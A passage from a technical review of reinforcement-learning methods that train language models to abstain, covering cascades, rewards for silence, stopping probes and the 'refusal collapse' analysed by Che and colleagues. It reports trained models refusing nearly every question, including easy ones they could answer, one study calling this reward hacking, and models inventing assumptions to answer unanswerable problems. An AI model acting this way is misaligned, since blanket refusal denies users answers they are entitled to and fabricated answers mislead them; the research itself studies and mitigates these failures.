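At λ = 1 this is 60%, not 50%. A model may therefore abstain because its reasoning is getting long, even if it would probably reach the right answer. This fits the wording of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined. Of these, 59% mentioned time or effort (for example, "This is taking too long") and 23% mentioned difficulty.

### Passing abstentions on

When a model abstains, another can also try the question. Mohamadi and colleagues call this cascading. A question goes first to the λ = 10 model, and each time a model abstains, the question passes to the next, in the order λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the results on MATH as each model is added.

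| Models in sequence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The full sequence came close to the 91.1% that the λ = 0 model achieved by majority vote over 16 samples, with about a tenth as many calls. However, the last model in the sequence may not be worth including. It turned 4.5 points of abstentions into 1.4 points of right answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one.

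The first four models together also improve little on the λ = 1 model alone. At a penalty of 1, the sequence scores 81.7 and the single model 81.4, but the sequence requires training four models. Cascading seems most useful when a designer needs to know which answers came from the most cautious model.

Self-cascading needs only one model. Whenever the model abstains, it gets the same question again, and random sampling may lead to a different line of reasoning. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about 79% of the newly answered puzzles were right. With a threshold of 50%, this suggests that many of the first abstentions came from one failed attempt rather than a puzzle beyond the model's ability. The gains on MATH were smaller, with the λ = 1 model reaching 90.3% when allowed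 up to 16 attempts.

### Raising the reward for silence

Jha and colleagues kept the penalty for errors at 1 and changed the reward for silence. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training, and without that option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%.

| Reward for silence | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
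|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

With the same reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen on 16%. Jha and colleagues say that larger models tolerate a reward for silence better, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. Granite's original accuracy was below the thresholds of 50% and 65%, while Qwen's was above both.

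Granite also lost very little reward by refusing every question at 0.3. Refusing everything earns 0.30 points per question, and the version trained at 0 would have averaged about 0.32 under the same reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so neither this gap nor a difference of a few percentage points in the table is meaningful.

On MATH, where the model has to write its own answer, the reward for abstaining had no effect. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, training raised its share of right answers from 46% to 66% and left its abstention rate at 0%.

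Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. Reinforcement learning can only encourage responses that the model produces. At an abstention rate of 0.03%, about one in 400 groups of eight samples contains an abstention, so the reward for silence is almost never applied. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by listing "I don't know" among the options.

As a remedy, they first trained the model on examples of abstention. One version replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". Another followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining.

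| Training on MATH | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (−0.25) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Random examples first (−0.5) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| R-Tuning examples first (−0.5) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

Jha and colleagues point out that the version with random examples made half as many errors as the original model and gave only about 10 points fewer right answers. Reinforcement learning alone is a fairer comparison. The examples solved the exploration problem by getting the model to abstain, but they also made it worse at mathematics. It gave 31 points fewer right answers than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, made only 8 points fewer errors, and was less accurate even on the problems it attempted.

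### How predictable the setting is

A fixed reward or penalty has the advantage of being a single number with a meaning outside the training run. A designer can derive it from how bad an error is compared with handing the question over, and anyone can check what confidence threshold it implies. In most of these experiments, raising the penalty for errors or the reward for silence also increased abstention, as it should.

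The amount of abstention is much harder to predict. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* repeated the training of Wei and colleagues with rewards for silence of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. At −1, where silence earns the same reward as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, which implies a threshold of only 5%, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further changed coverage little.

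GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely explanation. In a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, abstaining has an advantage of +1.29 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because the division removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. On questions that the model never gets right, a small gap therefore trains the model to abstain as strongly as a large one. The size of the reward for abstaining matters only in groups that also contain right answers.

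A fixed reward or penalty also doesn't ensure that a model applies the threshold to each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the model solved about 70% of the problems before training, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. At penalties below this break-even point, the model abstained on only 1–3% of test problems and still answered most of those whose individual success rate was under the threshold. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it abstained on 11% of the harder problems and 1% of the rest, and at four times, it abstained on nearly everything. The model's average accuracy seems to have mattered more than its chance of solving each problem, which would also explain the difference between Granite and Qwen.

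Total refusal at high settings is a separate problem, which Che and colleagues trace to training dynamics. At ordinary settings, the formula gives a starting point. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing λ by measuring errors and abstentions on a development set, which means training several models and keeping one.

### Stating the price in each prompt

A single model that adjusted to a stated penalty would avoid this repetition and let users choose their own level of risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For every training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, along with the scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t).

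They also give a rescaled version, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and silence earns 2t − 1. If silence earns a under this scheme, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + a)/2, so setting a to 2t − 1 makes the threshold t.

The same decisions are optimal under both versions, but the rescaled rewards stay between −1 and 1. The original penalty has no upper limit. It is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99.

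Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the original version, but its abstention rate barely responded to the stated threshold on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. These were preliminary runs of at most 60 training steps, so longer training might have done better. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from constantly changing thresholds, and then trained the model to report its confidence instead.

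Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH, with the penalty λ drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the one with stated penalties.

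They explain why a model can improve for a long time while ignoring the stated penalty. If its behavior doesn't depend on the penalty, its expected reward is the same as under a constant penalty equal to the average, so it can improve by learning one compromise policy. Reading the penalty helps only once the model has begun to respond to it. The same reasoning may explain why Wu and colleagues' model was too cautious at t = 0 and not cautious enough at t = 1.

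Kalai and colleagues propose stating penalties in test questions. This makes a test fairer to cautious models, but these two studies suggest that training on stated penalties is not enough to make a model adapt to them.

### Stopping partway through an answer

In all of these designs, the model receives its reward for silence after it finishes reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* instead lets the model stop at any token, which saves the computation needed to finish an answer that would be wrong.

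A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. The expected reward for continuing to the end therefore equals the probability that the final answer will be right, so the model should stop as soon as this probability falls below r. With r = 0.3, for example, it stops once the probability drops below 30%.

The study left the language model unchanged and added a small network, called a probe, that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal activations. The study generated complete solutions, labelled each one right or wrong, and trained the probe to predict that label from the activations at every point in the solution.

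If the estimates were exact, the rule would earn at least as much on average as either always finishing or always stopping, but it could still stop too soon. Suppose the chance of success is 28% and r is 0.3, but the next few lines of reasoning will reveal whether the approach works. The chance will rise to 80% with probability 0.35 and fall to zero otherwise. Waiting and then stopping only in the bad case earns an average of 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.48. The rule stops immediately and earns 0.3. The study's analysis allows for such recoveries and shows that, without them, the rule does at least as well as any single check at a fixed point.

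The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini. The gains were largest on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When the models finished every attempt, Phi-3 solved 16% of these problems and Qwen 43%. When the rule stopped 90% of attempts, selective accuracy rose to 64% for Phi-3 and 91% for Qwen. The best alternatives, which could stop an attempt only before the answer began or once it reached a fixed number of tokens, reached 34% and 75%. At this extreme setting, Phi-3 solved about 6% of all the problems, down from 16%. On GSM8K, where both models already got nearly 90% right, stopping 10% of attempts raised selective accuracy to 92%.

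The rule saved fewer tokens than a probe that decided from the question alone, because it waited for evidence before stopping. When the rule stopped 10% of attempts, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as the probe. When it stopped 90%, it saved 92–95% as many.

A probe trained on GSM8K also did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the features of one test.

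The study set the cut-off on a small sample of held-out problems to reach a target abstention rate, and the actual rate on new problems was on average within 1.2 percentage points of the target. A designer who wants a different rate only needs to move the cut-off, whereas changing the reward or fine in the other designs requires another training run with an uncertain result.

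## Prevent the model from refusing everything

At worst, a fixed reward trains a model to abstain on nearly every question, including ones it could answer. This refusal collapse can happen even when the reward looks far too small to cause it.

The most puzzling case comes from *To Answer or to Abstain*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent that answers questions by querying Wikipedia over up to 20 turns. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and replying "not enough information" earned a fixed amount. Some runs applied GRPO directly, while others first trained the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts.

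| Reward for silence | Threshold | Direct: right / abstained | After supervised start: right / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.3% / 1.7% | 55.2% / 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0% / 99.9% | – |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% / 99.9% | – |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0% / 92.1% | 48.8% / 23.9% |
| 0.40 | 40% | – | 46.9% / 33.8% |
| 0.60 | 60% | – | 43.8% / 42.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | – | 42.6% / 44.1% |

With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeds 5%. But the agent trained on this reward without a supervised start abstained on 99.9% of the questions and averaged about 0.05 points per question. The agent trained with no reward for abstaining would have averaged 0.49 under the same scoring. The study calls the first agent's behavior reward hacking, although that term usually describes a model getting a high reward in an unintended way, and this agent's reward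 was low.

After the initial supervised training, the same kind of reward did not cause the agent to abstain on everything. Abstention rose gradually, and when the reward for abstaining was 0.80, the agent answered too often, averaging 0.78 points when it would have earned 0.80 by always abstaining.

### How a reward of 0.05 acts like a reward of 1

GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains much of the puzzle, because it cancels out the size of the abstention reward when every other response in the group scores 0. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one abstention, worth 0.05, and seven wrong answers, worth 0. The mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the abstention's advantage is 0.04375/0.0165, or √7, about 2.65. If the abstention were worth 1, the reward, mean and standard deviation would all be 20 times larger, and the advantage would still be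 √7.

The result changes if one of the seven answers is right. The next table compares the two groups and also lists the advantages computed by subtracting the mean without dividing.

| Group | Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong, one abstention | Abstention | 0.05 | +2.65 | +0.044 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −0.006 |
| One right, six wrong, one abstention | Right | 1 | +2.64 | +0.869 |
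| | Abstention | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.081 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −0.40 | −0.131 |

When exactly one answer in the group is right, abstaining scores below the group's average, but its advantage after the division is only −0.25, compared with +2.65 when no answer is right. If each attempt at a question has a 10% chance of being right, all seven attempts fail in 48% of groups, and the abstention's average advantage across all groups is about +1.1. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards abstaining, even though a 10% chance of being right is above the 5% threshold for answering.

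For groups of eight with one abstention, this average changes sign when the chance of success, p, is about 24%. For groups of 16, the size used in *To Answer or to Abstain*, it changes sign at about 16%. Without the division, the average in a group of eight is 7/8 × (0.05 − p), which changes sign at exactly 5%.

The effective threshold rises further as abstentions become common. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the reward for abstaining. Training then encourages answering only if more than half of answers are correct. An agent that has not yet learned to search could easily start with accuracy below these thresholds, and the more it abstains, the harder it becomes for it to return to answering.

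Two details of the training probably made this worse. The study normalized the outcome reward separately from the citation rewards. If it had added them together first, a difference of 0.05 in the outcome reward would have been small beside the differences in citation scores. The study also used no KL anchor. In addition, refusing is easier than searching successfully, which the study calls a natural bias towards "lazy refusal".

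Before any reinforcement learning, the agent with the supervised start already answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly and never abstained. Groups containing only errors and abstentions must therefore have been much rarer, which is why the supervised start helped.

### Groups without a right answer

Gao and colleagues measured how often groups of responses in ordinary question answering contain only wrong answers and abstentions. They sampled eight responses per question from untrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups with no abstentions and groups whose responses were all of one kind, which provide no training signal. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

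Gao and colleagues trained Llama with ternary rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly and the share of right answers fell, a pattern they call the "abstention trap". They repeated the training with 64, 128 and 256 questions per update, and accuracy dropped early in all three runs. With 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything, so every group had identical rewards and learning stopped.

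It is partly a good sign that these groups predominate, because it means untrained models abstain mostly on questions they get wrong. A model should learn to abstain on questions it never gets right. Abstention becomes harmful when it spreads to questions the model can answer, and the group counts alone do not explain that spread.

### A decision that all questions share

Che and colleagues explain the spread with a simplified model of the choice of whether to answer. Each question gets a score v, and the logistic function σ converts the score into a probability of answering. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −7 gives about 0.1%.

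If every question had its own independent score, training would work as intended. The score would rise on questions where answering pays and fall on the others, and with a weak KL anchor the result would approach Chow's rule. In a neural network, however, questions share parameters. Che and colleagues represent this with the formula

v = c₀ + c₄ × φ

where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that differs between questions, and c₀ and c₄ are the same for all of them. Lowering c₀ makes the model less likely to answer any question.

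Suppose the error penalty λ is 4.5, which sets the threshold for answering at 82%. The model has a 25% chance of success on hard questions, which make up four-fifths of the set, and a 95% chance on the easy ones. Answering a hard question earns −3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.725. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.145 points over the whole set. A model that answers everything averages −2.36. Lowering c₀ quickly reduces that loss, but it also makes the model less likely to answer the easy questions.

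This drift occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, which means the average chance of success is below the confidence threshold. In the example, the average is 39% and the threshold is 82%. In Che and colleagues' model, collapse also requires a shared decision and a reward that treats abstention as one of the language model's possible actions. Removing any of these three conditions prevents collapse.

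The condition is probably common on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others got at most half of their attempts right, and they would presumably have done no better on the questions they declined.

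### Why the KL anchor gives way

The KL anchor is supposed to prevent drift of this kind. Che and colleagues show that its pull weakens at the same rate as the signal from the reward. For a question whose original score was v₀, training changes the score in proportion to

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first two factors are the probabilities of answering and of abstaining. Inside the brackets, (1 + λ)p − λ is the expected score for answering, and β(v − v₀) is the pull of an anchor with weight β. When the model almost never answers, the first factor multiplies everything in the brackets by nearly zero. A small change in v then barely alters the model's behavior, so it barely changes the expected reward or the KL penalty.

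The table applies the formula to the example, with an anchor weight of 0.001 and a model that originally answered 88% of the time. For simplicity, the chance of answering is the same for every question.

| Chance of answering | Push from the reward towards abstaining | Pull from the anchor towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.000009 |

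The anchor's pull becomes about 50 times weaker here as the model moves away from its starting point, when it should become stronger. The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also limited. In this example it is about 2.1, which lowers the score by 0.002 points after multiplying by the anchor weight, while total refusal raises it by more than 2 points. Che and colleagues calculate from leaderboard results that the weight would have to be between 0.04 and 0.14 to make total refusal score worse than the original model. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range.

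A designer who watches only the average reward would see steady improvement as the model stops answering. In the example, the average rises from about −2 towards 0. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The average would also rise if the model were learning to answer only the easy questions, so the designer couldn't tell the two cases apart until the average became clearly positive.

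In this theory the collapse eventually ends. The few answers the model still samples come increasingly from questions it gets right, so answering starts to bring a positive reward on average. But recovery can be extremely slow. In one simulation the average reward became positive after about 11,500 steps, and the model's most likely response to any question remained a refusal until at least step 30,000. In some other settings the model had not recovered after 10 million steps.

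The simulations also support the condition. Half the questions had a 90% chance of success and half had a 20% chance, for an average of 55%. At λ = 4.5, the best policy with a strong confidence signal answered 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none after 10,000 steps. At λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, the model learned the best policy.

### When any penalty becomes a penalty of 1

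The results so far do not depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues find that this division speeds up the collapse while the model still answers fairly often. Once answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, the division also cancels the effect of the chosen penalty.

As with the search agent, a single answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong. A penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the effective threshold for answering is 50% instead of 90%.

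At λ = 4.5, this means that training encourages answers to questions with a success rate between 50% and 82%, even though these answers lose points under the reward. As long as the model still answers such questions often, training discourages it from doing so. Che and colleagues predict that the two effects will balance when about one response per group is an answer. The abstention rate on these questions would then depend on the group size instead of the penalty.

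The experiment testing this part of the theory trained only a four-parameter decision rule, using answers that a fixed language model had generated beforehand. When answers were rare, the push towards or away from answering was the same at λ = 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. The point at which the penalty stopped mattering moved by a factor of 3.8 when the group size increased from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

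### Tests on whole models

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Four-fifths were questions the model got right 15–35% of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was again 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the probability of answering could be measured exactly. The training did not divide by the standard deviation.

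Che and colleagues then tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of the training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer correctly. When they removed the option to refuse and sampled 256 answers to each question, between 94% and 97% of the answers were right throughout training.

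A control run used the same questions, anchor and random numbers but left out the rewards on the hard questions. Its median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check. This is strong evidence that the rewards on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the training signal from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of questions, and the signal from the anchor was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

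A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, even though this model was more cautious to begin with. When offered the option to refuse, it attempted only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering easy questions plummeted by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 by step 8,000, but the average was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. The control run rose to 0.93 in the first ten steps.

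### How well the condition predicts other runs

Che and colleagues built their training set to meet the condition, so runs from other studies are a better test of how useful the condition is. The table compares the threshold in several runs with the available evidence about average success.

| Run | Threshold | Average success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama, ternary reward | 50% | 39–45% before training | Abstained on 54%; a run with small batches refused everything |
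| Gao and colleagues, Qwen, ternary reward | 50% | 23–56% before training | Abstained on 83% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles, λ = 5 | 83% | At most 53% before training; 84% after training at λ = 0 | Abstained mostly on hard puzzles |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles, λ = 10 | 91% | Same | Nearly total refusal, then recovery |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles, λ = 20 | 95% | Same | Total refusal |
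| *To Answer or to Abstain*, direct, silence pays 0.05 | 5% | 49% after training with silence at 0 | Total refusal |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*, supervised start, silence pays 0.80 | 80% | 53% before reinforcement learning | Abstained on 44% |

For Gao and colleagues, each range starts at the share of questions the untrained model got right and ends at that share plus the share it abstained on, since it might have answered some of those correctly. Llama clearly met the condition, and Qwen probably did, because it got only 34% of its attempts right. Both abstained heavily after training. But the condition was the same for every batch size, and only the smallest batch led to total refusal. Smaller batches give noisier updates, and more of them for the same number of questions, which may have contributed to the refusal.

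The condition fits the puzzle runs well only when applied to the accuracy the model could reach. Qwen3-1.7B initially ran out of space so often that it could have solved at most 53% of the puzzles, so it met the condition at λ = 5, 10 and 20 when training began. At λ = 5, it improved enough that answering everything would roughly have broken even. At λ = 10 and 20, even 84% accuracy would have been too low, and the model stopped answering only in those two runs. This evidence comes from only a few runs, and the condition does not explain why the λ = 10 model recovered within about 220 steps while the λ = 20 model never did.

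Granite's medical runs and those in *Honesty Is a Race* also fit this pattern, because abstention became common in both only when always answering would have earned less reward than always abstaining.

The results for the search agents contradict the condition in both directions. The agent trained directly collapsed at a threshold of 5%, although its average success rate was probably higher than that, since the model reached 49% under a slightly different reward. The agent with the supervised start did not collapse, although its average success rate was well below its threshold of 80%. The condition uses the threshold implied by the reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change that threshold. The supervised agent also never abstained at the start, so its early groups contained few abstentions to reinforce.

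### The successful ternary runs

Wei and colleagues reduced errors with a ternary reward, and their trained models still answered about half the questions or more. Pan and colleagues used the same learning rate and anchor weight, and their run with the fixed ternary reward also avoided collapse. Che and colleagues give three reasons why these results don't contradict their theory. First, both studies used λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Second, the training questions in the two studies may not have met the condition, since questions are easier for models when they come with retrieved documents or when researchers have selected them. Third, the average reward also rises during a collapse.

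The first reason is sound, but it only rules out the distortion of the threshold. The second is plausible but uncertain. Even if every question that Wei and colleagues' Llama declined before training counted as right, its average success on their four test sets with retrieved documents would be only 45.9%, below the 50% threshold. But the model trained on only one of those sets, CRAG, which may have been easier than the others.

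The third reason hardly applies to Wei and colleagues' runs, because they reported right answers and abstentions as well as the average score. Llama's share of right answers was higher after ternary training than before. The third reason applies better to Pan and colleagues' runs, which lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, though Che and colleagues' models collapsed in ten steps.

The theory's proofs cover a simplified decision rule, not an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to decide and to answer. The experiments show that such a model can still collapse, but they forced it to choose between two symbols at the start. A model that declines in its own words, perhaps after a page of reasoning, may behave differently. All the models tested came from one family and answered short factual questions. The analysis also leaves out common features of training, such as the cap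 on the size of each update.

### Steps that reduce the risk

Starting with supervised training has the most direct evidence. With a reward of 0.20 for abstaining, the search agent abstained on 92.1% of questions without supervised training and 23.9% with it. No run tested a reward of 0.05 after supervised training, but it seems unlikely to cause a collapse, since much larger rewards did not. The supervised examples should probably show the model succeeding at the task. Jha and colleagues used examples that replaced answers with "I don't know", which got their model to abstain but made it worse at mathematics.

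Training the model to answer before training it to abstain follows the same reasoning, because it makes groups without a right answer less common. Gao and colleagues' method adjusts the reward to each question, but in its first stage they gave half the questions a binary reward instead. The final model got 42.7% of Natural Questions right, compared with 36.0% without that stage. But when every question had a binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce, so the first stage has to preserve some. The evidence for fixed rewards is indirect, since they did not combine this stage with one.

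Before training, a designer can measure the model's average accuracy on the training questions when it cannot abstain, and compare that accuracy with the threshold. If the accuracy is lower, the designer can reduce the penalty, improve the model first or add easier questions. Che and colleagues' theory and most of the fixed-reward runs support this check, but the check would not have predicted the search agent's collapse at 0.05. Adding too many easy questions can also make the model abstain too rarely. When Gao and colleagues used their own method to train a model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions.

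Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps the threshold where the designer set it. This follows from the arithmetic, and the tests of the small decision rule agree with it. But this step cannot prevent collapse by itself. Che and colleagues' language models and Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 20 model all refused nearly everything even without the division.

Changing the anchor is less well tested. Che and colleagues show that a penalty on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the roles of the original and trained models, would keep pulling the model back as it approached refusing everything. An entropy bonus, a common reward for varied responses, would weaken, as the ordinary anchor does. They did not train a language model with the reverse penalty, and they mainly propose to stop rewarding abstention and instead train the model to report its confidence.

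Discarding groups in which every response has the same reward doesn't change the direction of training, because those groups contribute zero to the update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with new samples until every group in the update has some variation in reward. If a collapsed model answers once in 1,000 responses, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so DAPO needs about 125 times as many samples for each update. Each update is larger, but the expected push from the reward per sampled response is the same.

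This scheme weakens the anchor, which acts once per update, because the same amount of sampling produces only about 1/125 as many updates. In practice, the sampling may never finish. When Che and colleagues tried the method with their small decision rule, it used up its sampling budget at the first step. *To Answer or to Abstain* applied a related filter before training, removing questions the model always got right or always got wrong in a trial run, but its agent still collapsed.

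## Charge for unnecessary refusals without forcing answers

An obvious remedy for collapse and over-refusal is to subtract a point whenever the model says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining −1, the formula for the confidence threshold gives −100%, so the model does better by answering however unlikely it is to be right. After rescaling so that abstaining earns 0 and a correct answer 1, a wrong answer earns 0.5, which means the model is rewarded for errors.

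A model trained on that reward alone would probably stop abstaining altogether. Designers therefore add questions that nobody can answer and reward the model for abstaining on them. How well this works depends on whether the model can recognize unanswerable questions, and on what it does with questions that others can answer but it cannot.

### When silence earns the same as an error

The binary reward is the mildest case, because abstaining earns no less than a wrong answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects abstention on unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of them answerable. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

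Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1% after training. In one problem that Shi and colleagues used, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Shi and colleagues deleted that condition, so many answers are possible. Instead of declining, the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

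*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of caution in larger models. The study tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions and compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. But both had learned to reason by imitating other models' worked solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward.

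Better evidence on that point comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories during supervised and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, checkable answers caused the drop, though they did not test a different reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the same explanation for models trained on GSM8K, where only a matching number earns a reward.

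More recent measurements show that the problem persists. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families and found that the gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in the reasoning versions.

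The effect of reasoning on abstention varies by model and by whether the model has access to documents. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about things added to Minecraft after a cut-off date. Thirteen of the models could be run with reasoning on or off. Without access to documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none, with an average loss of 14 percentage points. When the models received pages from an older copy of the game's wiki, the average loss was under one point, because six Qwen3 models improved by about as much as the other seven got worse. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. None of these comparisons changed the reward, so they can't show how much of the effect the reward causes.

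Shi and colleagues found a remedy that required no added penalty. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. Declining an answerable problem still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the UMWP questions, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still declined only 4% and needed 30% unanswerable problems to decline more often. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

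The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign that the models had learned the limits of their knowledge. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

### A charge and a reward for explaining

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) extends this approach with a penalty for unnecessary refusals. To make refusals useful, it also rewards the model for naming what is missing. For example, one problem says that cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y. A good refusal points out that y is undefined.

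The training set labels each problem as answerable or unanswerable, and the reward depends on the label:

| Response | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Every response in the required format earns one more point. A second language model, with 3 billion parameters, judges an explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation.

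Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and refusals written by DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which were unanswerable. They tested it on about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, ethics and other subjects.

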